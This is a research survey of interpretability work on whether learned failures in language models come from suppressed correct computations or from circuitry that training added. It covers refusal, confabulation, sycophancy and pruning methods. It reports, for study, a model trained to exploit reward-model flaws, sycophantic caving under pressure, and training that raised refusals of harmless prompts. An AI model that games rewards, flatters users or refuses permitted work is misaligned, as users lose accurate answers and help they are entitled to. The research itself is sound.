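# Suppression and added circuitry as explanations of learned failures in language models

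## What the two explanations claim

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one fragment at a time. Developers first train it to predict a large body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. The resulting assistants fail in recurring ways. They refuse harmless questions, agree with users who are wrong, answer requests they should refuse, and invent facts about people they have no information about. Such a failure is "learned" when it comes from training and recurs across prompts.

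Researchers who study the internals of language models explain learned failures in two ways. According to the suppression account, the model still contains the correct computation, but something reduces or blocks its effect on the output. According to the added-mechanism account, training created components dedicated to producing the bad behaviour. Repairing the first kind of failure means restoring the computation's effect, while repairing the second means removing the added components. An engineer who confuses the two may remove a component that did not cause the failure.

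### How a model arrives at the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers then revises in sequence. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens.

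Every layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens. A head gives a weight to each earlier position in the text and copies in information mostly from the positions with high weights, so a head working at the end of a question can fetch what the model has gathered about a name near its start. Multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, work on one position at a time. They transform what is already there and often supply stored facts. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the effect of layer k on the vector h at a position as

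hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ + MLPₖ

No component overwrites h. Each one reads it and adds a vector of its own, and the running total goes by the name of the residual stream. Over all n layers the equation unrolls into a plain sum,

hₙ = h₀ + (Attn₁ + MLP₁) + … + (Attnₙ + MLPₙ)

where h₀ is the vector for the token itself. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step between components.) From the final hₙ the model computes a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the higher the logit, the more probable the token.

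Because the components' outputs are summed, a computation can run and still have no effect on the model's output. A later component cannot erase what an earlier one wrote, but it can write an opposing vector that cancels it, or a larger one that favours a different token. Attention heads in later layers may also give little weight to the position that holds the useful information, so it never reaches the position where the model forms its answer.

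A base model has learned only to predict the next token. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) show the difference with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, where they work. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without conversation formatting, it continued with pickleball. When they put the same question in conversation format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Training on text prediction rewards guessing a plausible sport, but the model learned to decline during post-training.

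### Directions, features and circuits

Researchers describe what a model represents at a given point mostly in terms of directions. Take a set A of prompts that the model refuses and a set B of prompts that it answers, record the residual stream at the same layer for both, and subtract one average from the other:

r = mean(A) − mean(B)

Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a vector of length one, and the product r̂·h then measures how far any state h lies along the direction. Two edits follow. An experimenter can add the direction, replacing h with

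h + a·r

where the number a sets the strength, and a negative a pushes the opposite way. Or the experimenter can project the direction out, replacing h with

h − (r̂·h)r̂

which removes exactly as much of r̂ as the state contained and leaves the rest alone. If r̂ is (1, 0) and h is (3, 2), then r̂·h is 3. Adding 2r̂ gives (5, 2), and projecting r̂ out gives (0, 2). The same subtraction works on a model's weights: Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, applied it to every matrix that writes to the residual stream, after which no component could write along the chosen direction at all.

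The difference between the averages of two sets of states captures everything that separates them, including features irrelevant to the behavior being studied. Kazei subtracted the average state before wrong answers from the average state before refusals. The resulting direction was 63 degrees from the one a trained classifier found, because the difference of averages had also absorbed subject matter and dates. More than one direction can also produce the same behavior. Kazei found three directions for refusal, between 50 and 81 degrees apart, and pushing the state along any of them made the model open with refusal wording on most questions it would otherwise have answered wrongly. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that, for refusal in general, a direction that steers the behavior may capture only part of how the model represents it.

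A single neuron makes a poor unit of analysis, since it often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models pack more concepts into a vector than the vector has entries. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It is a second, small network that learns a long list of directions d₁, d₂, … and rewrites each state as a combination of a few of them:

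h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The autoencoder's training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of nonzero coefficients z. Each direction with its coefficient is a feature, and researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is active. The autoencoder in Kazei's study describes every state with 50 features out of 32,768. It accounts for only about half of the variance in the states, so whatever it fails to find may still be present in them.

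A circuit is a subset of a model's components or features, together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. To find circuits, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a stand-in of 30 million features, traced which features raised or lowered which others on a given prompt, and then tested the result by changing those features in the original model. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It takes the attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why a head attended to particular tokens.

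### Suppression, addition and reuse

Writing the residual stream as a sum lets us state both explanations more exactly. Suppose the right response begins with one token and the wrong response with another. Apart from the rescaling, the difference between their logits is a sum with one term per component. Let G be the total size of the terms that favour the right token, and B the total size of those that favour the wrong one. The model is more likely to give the wrong response than the right one when B exceeds G.

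The suppression account is a claim about G. On this account, the computation that feeds G on a healthy run also takes place on the failing run, but something then cancels, blocks or outweighs it. The added-mechanism account is a claim about B. Under it, B's terms come from components that training built and whose function is to produce the bad behaviour. Whether the correct signal is still present and where the competing signal came from are therefore separate questions. Evidence that the right answer survives inside the model doesn't show where the competing signal came from, although discussions often treat it as evidence that training added nothing.

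That rival may be new, or it may be an amplified version of something the base model already did, such as guessing. It may also be machinery that existed for another purpose and now has too much influence, which is the third position, reuse. Research on sycophancy, in which a model abandons correct answers under pressure, offers more than one type of explanation. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, conclude that pressure suppresses features of sound reasoning and activates no new sycophancy circuit. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) proposes suppression as a hypothesis, predicting that its traces should be stronger where the model was more confident of the right answer. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) and *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) find that caving in uses some of the same weights, neurons and attention heads as legitimately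 revising an answer, which is reuse.

The clearest small example of an added mechanism in Lindsey and colleagues' work comes from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning. One supposed flaw was that reward models gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. When someone asked the trained model for the best ingredient to put in a soup, it answered "Chocolate". Features representing the flaws themselves contributed to this answer, but a stronger contribution came from features for ordinary cooking topics, such as herbs, which now fed directly into the word "chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues infer that training had hardwired the model to favor chocolate whenever recipes came up.

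The features for herbs respond to recipes that have nothing to do with chocolate, so the suspected addition is their connection to one word. Any post-training changes weights, so in the loosest sense every failure that appears afterwards involves something added. If the added-mechanism account meant only that, it would apply to all these failures without explaining any of them. It is informative only when the new feature or connection is specific to the bad behaviour, so that removing it stops that behaviour and leaves the model's other behaviour intact.

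The same model also contained something closer to reuse of a learned concept. Its training texts had included fictional documents about the flaws of reward models, and one feature represented that topic. Lindsey and colleagues found the feature active in all 100 short conversations they tested on arbitrary subjects, but in only one when they presented the same messages without conversation formatting. The model had learned the concept by reading about it, and the concept had become a constant part of how it behaved as an assistant.

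### A default to decline, and how it misfires

The best-documented case of one signal suppressing another comes from research on invented answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced two parallel pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku as it responded to the question about Michael Batkin's sport. Features for sport promoted the name of a sport, while a group of features they labelled "can't answer" promoted an apology more strongly, and the model apologised. The "can't answer" features were activated by features that respond to nearly any conversation between a human and an assistant, so the model tends to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened this tendency.

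The model can answer questions about Michael Jordan because the name switches this tendency off. Features tied to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit both the "unfamiliar name" and the "can't answer" groups. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by raising and lowering the "known answer" features. When they raised them on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, occasionally chess. When they lowered them on the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

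The model can also invent an answer without any experimental intervention. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, it gave a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less widely known contributor to the study, it declined. On the Karpathy question, several "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They suppressed the tendency to decline, even though only Karpathy's name was familiar to the model and his papers were not. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited these features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features recovered and the model eventually refused.

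Some tests did not match the circuit's predictions. Raising the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal, and the interventions that did work had to be very strong compared with the features' natural activity. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Ferrando and colleagues had earlier found similar signals in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and their study gives more evidence about where the signals come from. They asked the model for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every one wrong. Using sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, they then looked for features that were active for one group and inactive for the other across all four types, and found the best ones in the middle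 layers. When they added the "unknown entity" direction to the post-trained chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed the direction from the chat model's weights, refusals fell sharply. (The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.) Google's post-training had included examples meant to encourage the model to refuse rather than invent an answer. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that post-training repurposed a recognition signal the base model already had.

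If Claude's circuit has a similar history, the invented Karpathy paper is a case of suppression by reuse. The tendency to decline, which was the right response, was active, but an older familiarity signal suppressed it. The link between conversation formatting and the tendency to decline is the desirable part of the circuit, and it seems to be the newest part, since a base model has no assistant role in which to decline anything.

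Not every model declines by default, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Kazei gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions, and it answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All 147 refusals were on questions about things later than its training data, so it seems to refuse when a question contains a cue about dates and to attempt an answer otherwise. When Kazei pushed the model's internal states strongly away from refusal on 30 of the refused questions, 77 per cent of the refusals became wrong answers. The same push on 30 correct answers left 93 per cent of them correct. Removing the refusal uncovered no hidden knowledge, because the model mostly had none.

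Kazei also searched all 32,768 features for one that marks an invented answer as such, and found only features for topics, phrasing and the format of an answer. On this evidence, most of the inventions are what the model does when a fact is missing and nothing intervenes. Neither explanation applies to them, because there is no mechanism for inventing and no finished refusal being suppressed. However, the feature that writes the refusal opening was active on every refusal and also on 49 per cent of the wrong answers, so in about half of them some part of a refusal was present and lost. Unlike Kazei, *H-Neurons* (2025) does identify a marker of invented answers. In several larger models, the activity of a small set of neurons, typically fewer than one in a thousand, is enough to detect such answers reliably. Both findings can hold, since Kazei limits the claim to one autoencoder at one point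 in one model, and a pattern spread over many neurons need not show up there as a single feature.

In the same study, Llama 3.2 3B refused 475 of the 487 recent questions that it could not answer correctly, so it is closer to Claude than to Qwen. Kazei suggests that post-training determines which response is the default. A finding of "suppressed" or "added" therefore applies to a particular model, and two assistants may invent the same answer for different reasons.

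### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

An assistant declines to discuss Michael Batkin in much the same words it uses to decline to explain how to build a weapon. If the same mechanism produces both refusals, training that adjusts it for one can make it fail at the other.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two kinds of refusal using 213 matched sets of four prompts. The prompts in each set share a topic and a sentence pattern, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. One prompt is about a fictional or unverifiable target, so the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Another is about a real but sensitive target, so the model should not answer. The other two are nearly identical to these but remove the obstacle to answering. Son and colleagues tested six models: assistants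 from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and a version of each that they had trained further in both kinds of refusal.

For each sort of refusal, the researchers computed a direction as the average difference between the refused prompts and their answerable copies. At the layer where the two directions agreed best, their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79 in all six models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The researchers then split each direction into a shared part, of length 0.92 to 0.95, and a part specific to one sort of refusal, of length 0.32 to 0.39. These lengths follow from the cosines by trigonometry, so they add no evidence that the directions agree.

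Son and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell safety refusals from their copies, then tested it on knowledge refusals. It was right 80 to 86 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals was right on safety refusals only 58 to 63 per cent of the time, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The two kinds of refusal therefore share a component, but a boundary drawn for one does not work equally well for the other. The parts specific to each kind separated only in the last layers, where the shared direction favoured words like "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the two kinds separated words about availability from words such as "illegal" and "privacy". Son and colleagues describe this process as committing to a refusal first and specifying its grounds afterwards.

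Much of this evidence is geometric, and Son and colleagues caution that the leftover part of a direction need not be a mechanism with its own effects. Their interventions provide uneven support. Adding either direction made the further-trained Llama model refuse harmless prompts much more often, but made the further-trained Gemma model refuse them only slightly more often. The prompts are also a favourable sample, because the researchers kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

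The training runs by Son and colleagues contain a more practical sign of shared machinery. When they trained the Llama assistant to decline questions beyond its knowledge, with no safety training at that stage, its refusals of harmless prompts in a standard safety test rose from 26 to 60 per cent. The Qwen assistant's refusals rose from 35 to 55 per cent, while the Gemma assistant's fell from 83 to 69 per cent. If a model reuses one general tendency to refuse, strengthening it for unanswerable questions would also increase refusals of harmless prompts, as happened in Llama and Qwen. This is an inference from behaviour, since Son and colleagues did not trace the circuits of those intermediate versions.

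Safety refusals mix old and new parts in another way. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, such as software backdoors, are active mainly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining. These features feed into general "harmful request" features, which are active mainly in conversations. The researchers suggest that a model learns its many concepts of harm during pretraining, and that post-training then connects them into a mechanism that triggers refusals.

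### Why one failure can fit both accounts

Suppressing a signal requires some component to do it. Ferrando and colleagues traced how the base model's recognition signals affect the recall of facts. In Gemma 2 2B, certain attention heads in the later layers attend to a name and retrieve facts about it. When Ferrando and colleagues added the "unknown entity" direction to a well-known name, those heads attended less to the name. This is suppression, because the model has stored the facts but fails to retrieve them. The direction can also be accurately described as a mechanism for blocking recall. If training had created the direction for that purpose, the failure would be a case of both suppression and an added mechanism.

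Similarly, adding a refusal direction to the residual stream with a negative coefficient a can be described either as removing refusal or as adding a vector that points towards compliance. The resulting state is identical under both descriptions, so measuring that state alone cannot show which one fits the model's history.

Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by checking the components that normally write the refusal signal. If these components still write it on a failing run and a later component cancels it, the correct computation survived. If they never write it, something earlier in the model failed and there is no suppressed signal to restore. Comparing the model with its base model can show where the cancelling component came from, and removing the component can show whether it has other functions. Kumarappan and Mujoo, for example, report evidence of suppression alongside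 tests showing that base models also give way to pressure. The base-model result counts against post-training as the cause.

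## How experiments tell suppression from addition

The answer a model chooses cannot show why it went wrong, because a weakened correct signal and a strengthened wrong one can lead to the same choice. Take a question with three possible answers, where the correct one has a logit of 4 and the two wrong ones have logits of 1 and 0. The model converts logits z into probabilities p with the softmax function:

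pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Lowering the correct logit or raising a wrong one then gives these probabilities:

| Case | Logits | Correct answer | First wrong answer | Second wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy run | 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correct logit lowered to 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Wrong logit raised to 5 | 4, 5, 0 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.005 |

In both failures, the same wrong answer is the most likely, with odds of about 2.7 to 1 over the correct answer. The failures can be distinguished only by the remaining answer, whose probability rises about twelvefold when the correct logit falls and drops by more than two thirds when the wrong logit rises. This is because the ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. Lowering the correct logit keeps the ratio between the two wrong answers at 2.7 to 1, while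 raising the logit of one wrong answer increases that ratio to 148 to 1.

This check is still weak evidence about mechanisms. Adding 4 to both wrong logits gives the same probabilities as subtracting 4 from the correct one, so a mechanism that favoured wrong answers in general would look like suppression. Training might also have built a component whose only function is to lower the correct logit. Experimenters therefore have to measure and edit the signals inside the model.

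### How normalisation blurs the distinction

Most current models rescale the residual stream before each component reads it and again before computing the logits. The usual method, RMSNorm, in effect divides the stream's state by its length. Suppose the correct signal has length 5 and makes up the whole state, so its rescaled length is 1. If another component then adds a perpendicular vector of length 12, the state's length becomes √(5² + 12²) = 13, and the signal's rescaled length falls to 5/13, or about 0.38. Later components therefore receive less than half as much of the correct signal, even though no component has changed the signal itself.

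Both accounts fit this failure. The signal has lost influence, as in suppression, but the only change is an added vector. Deleting the added vector restores the signal completely, and boosting the signal from 5 to 12 raises its share to 0.71. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes a related effect in ordinary processing. Components cannot detect the length of the residual stream, so when it is long they may write vectors too small to have much influence.

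Researchers can check for this effect by rerunning the model with the divisor fixed at its value from the healthy run. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with attention heads that take over when others fail, and the heads kept about 80 per cent of their measured response. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how models judge statements true or false, and attributed at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation it examined to rescaling. Rescaling was a minor factor in both studies, but neither examined a failure caused by post-training.

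### Restoring and injecting signals

A restoration test takes a signal that fell during a failure and resets it to its value from a healthy run. If suppression caused the failure, good behaviour should return. An added mechanism leaves the correct signal intact, so there is nothing to restore. In the example above, raising the correct answer's logit from 0 back to 4 returns its probability to 0.94. In the failure caused by an added mechanism, that logit is already 4.

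An experimenter who amplifies a signal beyond its healthy level can overpower an added mechanism and mistake the result for the restoration of a suppressed signal. In the second failure, for example, raising the correct logit to 6 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.73, although nothing had suppressed that logit.

What an experiment can show also depends on how much of the state the experimenter copies. Kumarappan and Mujoo replaced the entire internal state of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 18 or later with the state from a run without social pressure. This recovered 96.8 per cent of the lost probability of the correct answer. The result shows that the damage had happened by layer 18, but it doesn't support one account over the other, because replacing the entire state undoes both suppression and addition.

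A copied state can also help merely by displacing a harmful one. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports an example from indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model must finish a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and John then gives a drink to someone. The correct completion is "Mary", since John is the one giving. Early in training, a small model, Pythia 160M, preferred the repeated name, "John". Dahiya and Blondin replaced its internal state at the second "John" with the state from a matched prompt that had a different name there. This raised the logit of the correct name, relative to that of the repeated name, by 0.953. A random vector of the same length raised it by 0.920, so nearly all the benefit came from destroying the old state. Without the random control, the experiment would have looked like a successful restoration.

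A restoration test can fail even when suppression is real. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several reasons: the healthy value may not fit the context of the failing run, the model may have redundant circuits, or the behaviour may depend on many directions at once.

In an injection test, the experimenter takes the signal that rose during a failure and adds it to a healthy run. The failure should appear if the signal comes from an added mechanism, but also if the signal suppresses the correct computation. To separate these cases, the experimenter has to check whether the correct signal falls after the injection. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use refusal to show how little an injection alone establishes. If editing a state makes a model refuse, the edit changes refusal under the tested conditions, but this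 doesn't show that the model normally refuses by this route or that the edit will work against new jailbreaks.

Injecting a signal and removing it also measure different quantities. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for an idealised network. Let α be a component's activity in the run under study, β the effect of each unit of activity on the output, and δ the difference between its activity in another run and in this one. Copying in the other run's activity changes the output by βδ, while removing the component changes it by βα. If β is 1 and the activity is 0.1 in a healthy run and 3 in a failing one, injection into the healthy run shifts the output by 2.9 and removal shifts it by 0.1. The component is sufficient to cause the failure but unnecessary for healthy behaviour, so showing that a component is sufficient does not show that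 it is necessary, or the reverse.

### Resetting only what fell or only what rose

In a more selective test, experimenters list the features whose activity changed most during the failure, then reset only those whose activity fell or only those whose activity rose. Resetting the first group should repair the failure if suppression caused it, and resetting the second should repair it if an added mechanism did.

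Kumarappan and Mujoo ran this test on Llama with a sparse autoencoder at layer 19, using cases where Llama had adopted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question after several other models argued for it. They took the 100 features whose activations changed most under this pressure and reset them to their average values without it. This cut the probability of the wrong answer by 21.9 percentage points. Resetting only the features whose activations fell cut it by 15.6 points, and resetting only those whose activations rose had almost no effect. This result is their main feature-level evidence for suppression.

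Two details weaken the case for suppression. The correct answer gained only 3.5 points from the full reset, and most of the remaining probability went to the other two wrong answers. In the three-answer example, by contrast, undoing suppression returns nearly all the probability to the correct answer and lowers the probability of both wrong ones. The reset therefore removed support for the answer the other models had argued for without restoring much of the correct computation.

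The other difficulty is the choice of layer. Kumarappan and Mujoo's patching experiments place the damage between layers 14 and 18. If a risen signal suppressed the correct computation at layer 15, resetting that signal at layer 19 would come too late. A null result from resetting risen features at a late layer therefore does not rule out an earlier component that suppresses the computation, whether training built that component or reused it. Repeating the reset inside the damaged layers would be a stronger test.

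### When components back each other up

Ablation tests for an added mechanism by removing the suspected component and checking whether the failure stops. It seems the simplest test, but it becomes unreliable when another component can take over. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with no post-training as an assistant, three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing the correct name in the Mary and John test. When Gong and colleagues removed all three, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

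*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes such arrangements as logic gates. In an AND gate, a component works only if all its inputs are present. In an OR gate, any one input is enough. In an ADDER gate, every input contributes its own share. Experimenters can look for these inputs by putting values from a failing run into a healthy one (noising) or values from a healthy run into a failing one (denoising). Noising one input of an AND gate breaks it, so the test finds every input. Noising one input of an OR gate changes little because the others still work, so the test misses backups. Denoising finds the inputs of an OR gate, since restoring any one of them is enough, but it can miss those of an AND gate, since restoring one input does nothing while another is still missing.

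Testing one component at a time can lead to the wrong explanation of a learned failure. Suppose good behaviour needs two components and training has weakened both. Restoring either one alone doesn't fix the failure, so the experimenter may wrongly reject suppression. Or suppose training built two components that can each cause the bad behaviour. Removing one leaves the failure in place, so the experimenter may wrongly reject addition.

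Backups also affect what counts as an adequate circuit. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the behaviour with the rest of the model disabled, and complete if removing it from the model destroys the behaviour. A faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR gate, so a search for a small faithful circuit tends to leave backups out. Chen and colleagues combined noising and denoising to find circuits in GPT-2 small. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone. The OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, and the AND gates joined components with different functions.

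A backup may be almost undetectable in an intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component if researchers measure each component only while the main ones are working. They therefore measure a component's effect twice, once with the main set in place and once without it, and use the growth as its score:

score = (effect of removal after the main set has gone) − (effect of removal in the intact model)

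This score ranked the known backups above other heads with an accuracy of 0.941, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665.

Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on after damage. They studied four chat models judging whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried over half of the signal for the verdict. The researchers varied this signal by a dose λ, where 1 is its healthy value, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. They then measured how much each later component r supported the verdict:

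E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 1 and γ is −2, the component opposes the correct verdict on a healthy run (E = −1) but supports it when the signal is deleted (E = 1). An experimenter who only deletes the signal may conclude that a backup has become active, although the component has followed the same rule throughout. Of 81 components tested, 68 followed a linear rule of this kind, and 52 of these were counterweights with a negative γ. These proportions do not describe whole models, because the researchers chose components that write words connected with truth and falsehood.

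The two studies are easier to reconcile than their wording suggests. The backups in Gong and colleagues' experiment contributed 0.57 before anything was removed, so they were already weakly active. On the same GPT-2 task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the linear rule, and all seven were counterweights.

Healthy models contain many components that push against the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in the base versions of their chat models. A component that opposes the right answer in a failing run is therefore evidence of harmful suppression only if its effect is larger than in a healthy run. The ablation method also matters, because setting a neuron to zero may remove its signal, reverse it or push it far beyond its normal range, depending on the prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward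 models, also warns that zeroing components can create internal states the model does not normally produce.

### Circuits that explain success but miss errors

Researchers often find a circuit for a task and then explain a failure by something that happened to that circuit. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such circuits reproduce a model's mistakes. They compared the circuit's choice with the full model's on each prompt, and scored the prompts the model answered correctly separately from those it got wrong.

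On the Mary and John task, four circuits for GPT-2 small matched 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the model's correct choices but only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of its errors. Researchers had assembled one of them, a well-known circuit, by hand, and automated methods produced the other three. When the full model chose the wrong name, the circuits usually chose the right one. The model makes errors on fewer than one prompt in a hundred on this task, so a circuit can fail to reproduce most of these errors and still have a high average score.

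The gap varied between tasks. On a task about completing Python documentation, one circuit matched errors slightly more often than correct choices. Errors also tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance can reverse them. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally narrow margins, the gap shrank or disappeared in several tests with science questions, but it remained in all the circuits for the Mary and John task.

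To find the missing causes, the researchers restored some of the attention heads that the hand-built circuit had left out, each at specific positions in the sentence. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 model errors, the larger circuit reproduced 75.1 per cent of the errors, up from 14.2 per cent, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3 per cent of the errors. Biasing the circuit's output towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4 per cent, so the larger circuit reflected something about which prompts go wrong.

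The restored heads mostly acted through components already in the circuit. Some carried information about the object in the sentence to heads that normally stop the model from copying the repeated name. In 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors, replacing this information with the information for the word "snack" brought back the correct name. These errors look more like reuse of existing components than a dedicated error mechanism, since ordinary context disturbs components that usually help.

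If the circuit that produces correct answers is also active during a failure, that alone does not establish suppression. A suppression explanation must also predict the particular wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues think a circuit must reproduce the model's errors, but they consider this test insufficient because two different mechanisms could make the same mistakes.

### Comparing a model with its earlier versions

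The accounts also predict different changes between a base model and its post-trained version. If post-training added the mechanism, the relevant component or connection should be absent from the base model. If the failure comes from reuse, the component should already exist there with another function or a smaller influence. If the failure comes from suppression, the correct computation should exist in both models, but the suppressor may have formed before or during post-training.

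The comparison is fair only if both models can answer the questions correctly without pressure. Kumarappan and Mujoo therefore used only questions that both models in a pair had answered correctly, with a probability above 0.8, before any pressure, and compared how often each model changed its answer under pressure. Even then, two models can make the same mistake through different mechanisms.

Comparing features between models is also difficult because separately trained autoencoders divide internal states into different features. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) makes the features directly comparable by applying one autoencoder, trained on the base model, to both the base and the post-trained model. But this autoencoder may have no feature for something that post-training created, so the method favours findings of continuity. An autoencoder trained on states from both models would be less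 biased against additions.

Researchers can also compare many stages of a single training run, as Dahiya and Blondin did for the Pythia models that preferred the repeated name. In Pythia 160M, accuracy in choosing between the two names fell to 31.7 per cent at training step 2,000, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and later recovered almost fully. General text prediction kept improving throughout, so the drop did not mean the whole model was getting worse.

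At the low point, a set of attention heads was copying the repeated name into the output. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with their average output on prompts without repetition, and the correct name gained on the repeated one in all four models they tested. They also used a stricter measure that required the correct name to gain on an unrelated third name as well, because weakening one wrong answer can leave another in front, as in the three-answer example. On this measure, the correct name gained on average in all four models, but the improvement was statistically clear in only two.

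The mature model solves the problem by suppressing the repeated name. In Pythia 160M, the head that contributes most to this suppression gave the second mention of the name less than 1 per cent of its attention at step 2,000 and 85 per cent at step 3,000. When the researchers copied the mature head's weights into the early model, the correct name went from trailing by 0.753 to leading by 0.849. Across three model sizes, the transplant closed 35 to 68 per cent of the gap between the early and final scores.

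In this case the added component fixes the failure, and correct behaviour depends on suppression. The early model had yet to develop an important part of the correct computation, so it was not blocking a finished version of it. A researcher with only the final model would find a useful suppressor but no evidence of the earlier period when nothing suppressed copying. The study does not explain why copying develops first, and its models are small and had no post-training, so it shows one way a failure could develop but not how common that is.

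Researchers can test indirectly whether a computation survived by training the failing model on a few examples of good behaviour and measuring how quickly it recovers. Fast recovery is consistent with suppression, because the model only has to reconnect or strengthen something it still has. But recovery can also be fast if a few updates cancel a small added mechanism, or if the model learns the behaviour afresh from related knowledge. A comparison model that never had the behaviour, trained on the same examples, helps rule out fresh learning. Researchers also need to check the content of the recovered answers, because the model may have relearned only their form.

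### Removing individual weights

Activation edits change a model while it runs, whereas pruning sets some of its weights permanently to zero. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), a method of looking for weights that support one behaviour and contribute little to others.

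They start with examples of the target behaviour, such as harmful answers from a model whose refusals they have disabled. For each prompt and response, they calculate the loss, which is high when the model finds the response improbable:

L = −log p(response | prompt)

Each weight W then receives the score

I = W · ∂L/∂W

averaged over the examples. The derivative ∂L/∂W is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Setting W to zero changes the loss by roughly −I. If W is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.2, then I is −0.1, and removing the weight should raise the loss by about 0.1. The model would find the harmful response less probable, so the weight supports it. A positive score means the reverse: the weight holds the harmful response back, and removing it would make that response more likely. B-TAP prunes only weights with negative scores.

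A weight may support harmful answers simply because the model needs it for writing any answer. Orgad and colleagues therefore score the weights a second time on ordinary instructions. They ignore the sign here, because a large effect in either direction suggests that the weight matters. If T is the set of weights with the strongest support for the target behaviour and P is the set most important for ordinary tasks, they prune the set difference

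S = T − P

which contains the weights that are in T but not in P. They choose the sizes of T and P on separate validation data. To check the result, they also prune random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model, as well as the weights ranked just below the chosen ones.

Orgad and colleagues report that pruning S greatly reduces harmful answers and leaves other abilities mostly intact, which means the model needed those weights for much of the behaviour. S is not sufficient for the behaviour, because harmful answers also depend on grammar, knowledge and other general machinery, and a model that keeps only S cannot produce coherent text.

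Subtracting P removes from S any weight that serves both harmful answers and ordinary tasks, so B-TAP cannot measure how much of a behaviour comes from reuse. Its success is still informative because it could have failed. When Orgad and colleagues tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities.

A weight that supports a harmful answer gets a negative score whether it helps produce the answer, as the added-mechanism account predicts, or suppresses a refusal that would otherwise replace it. To distinguish these cases, Orgad and colleagues also test pruned models whose refusals they have disabled. The score also estimates the effect of removing only one weight at a time, and Chen and colleagues found that estimates of this kind under noising miss the inputs of OR gates. B-TAP could therefore miss backup weights, which matter only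 after others have been removed.

### What each account predicts
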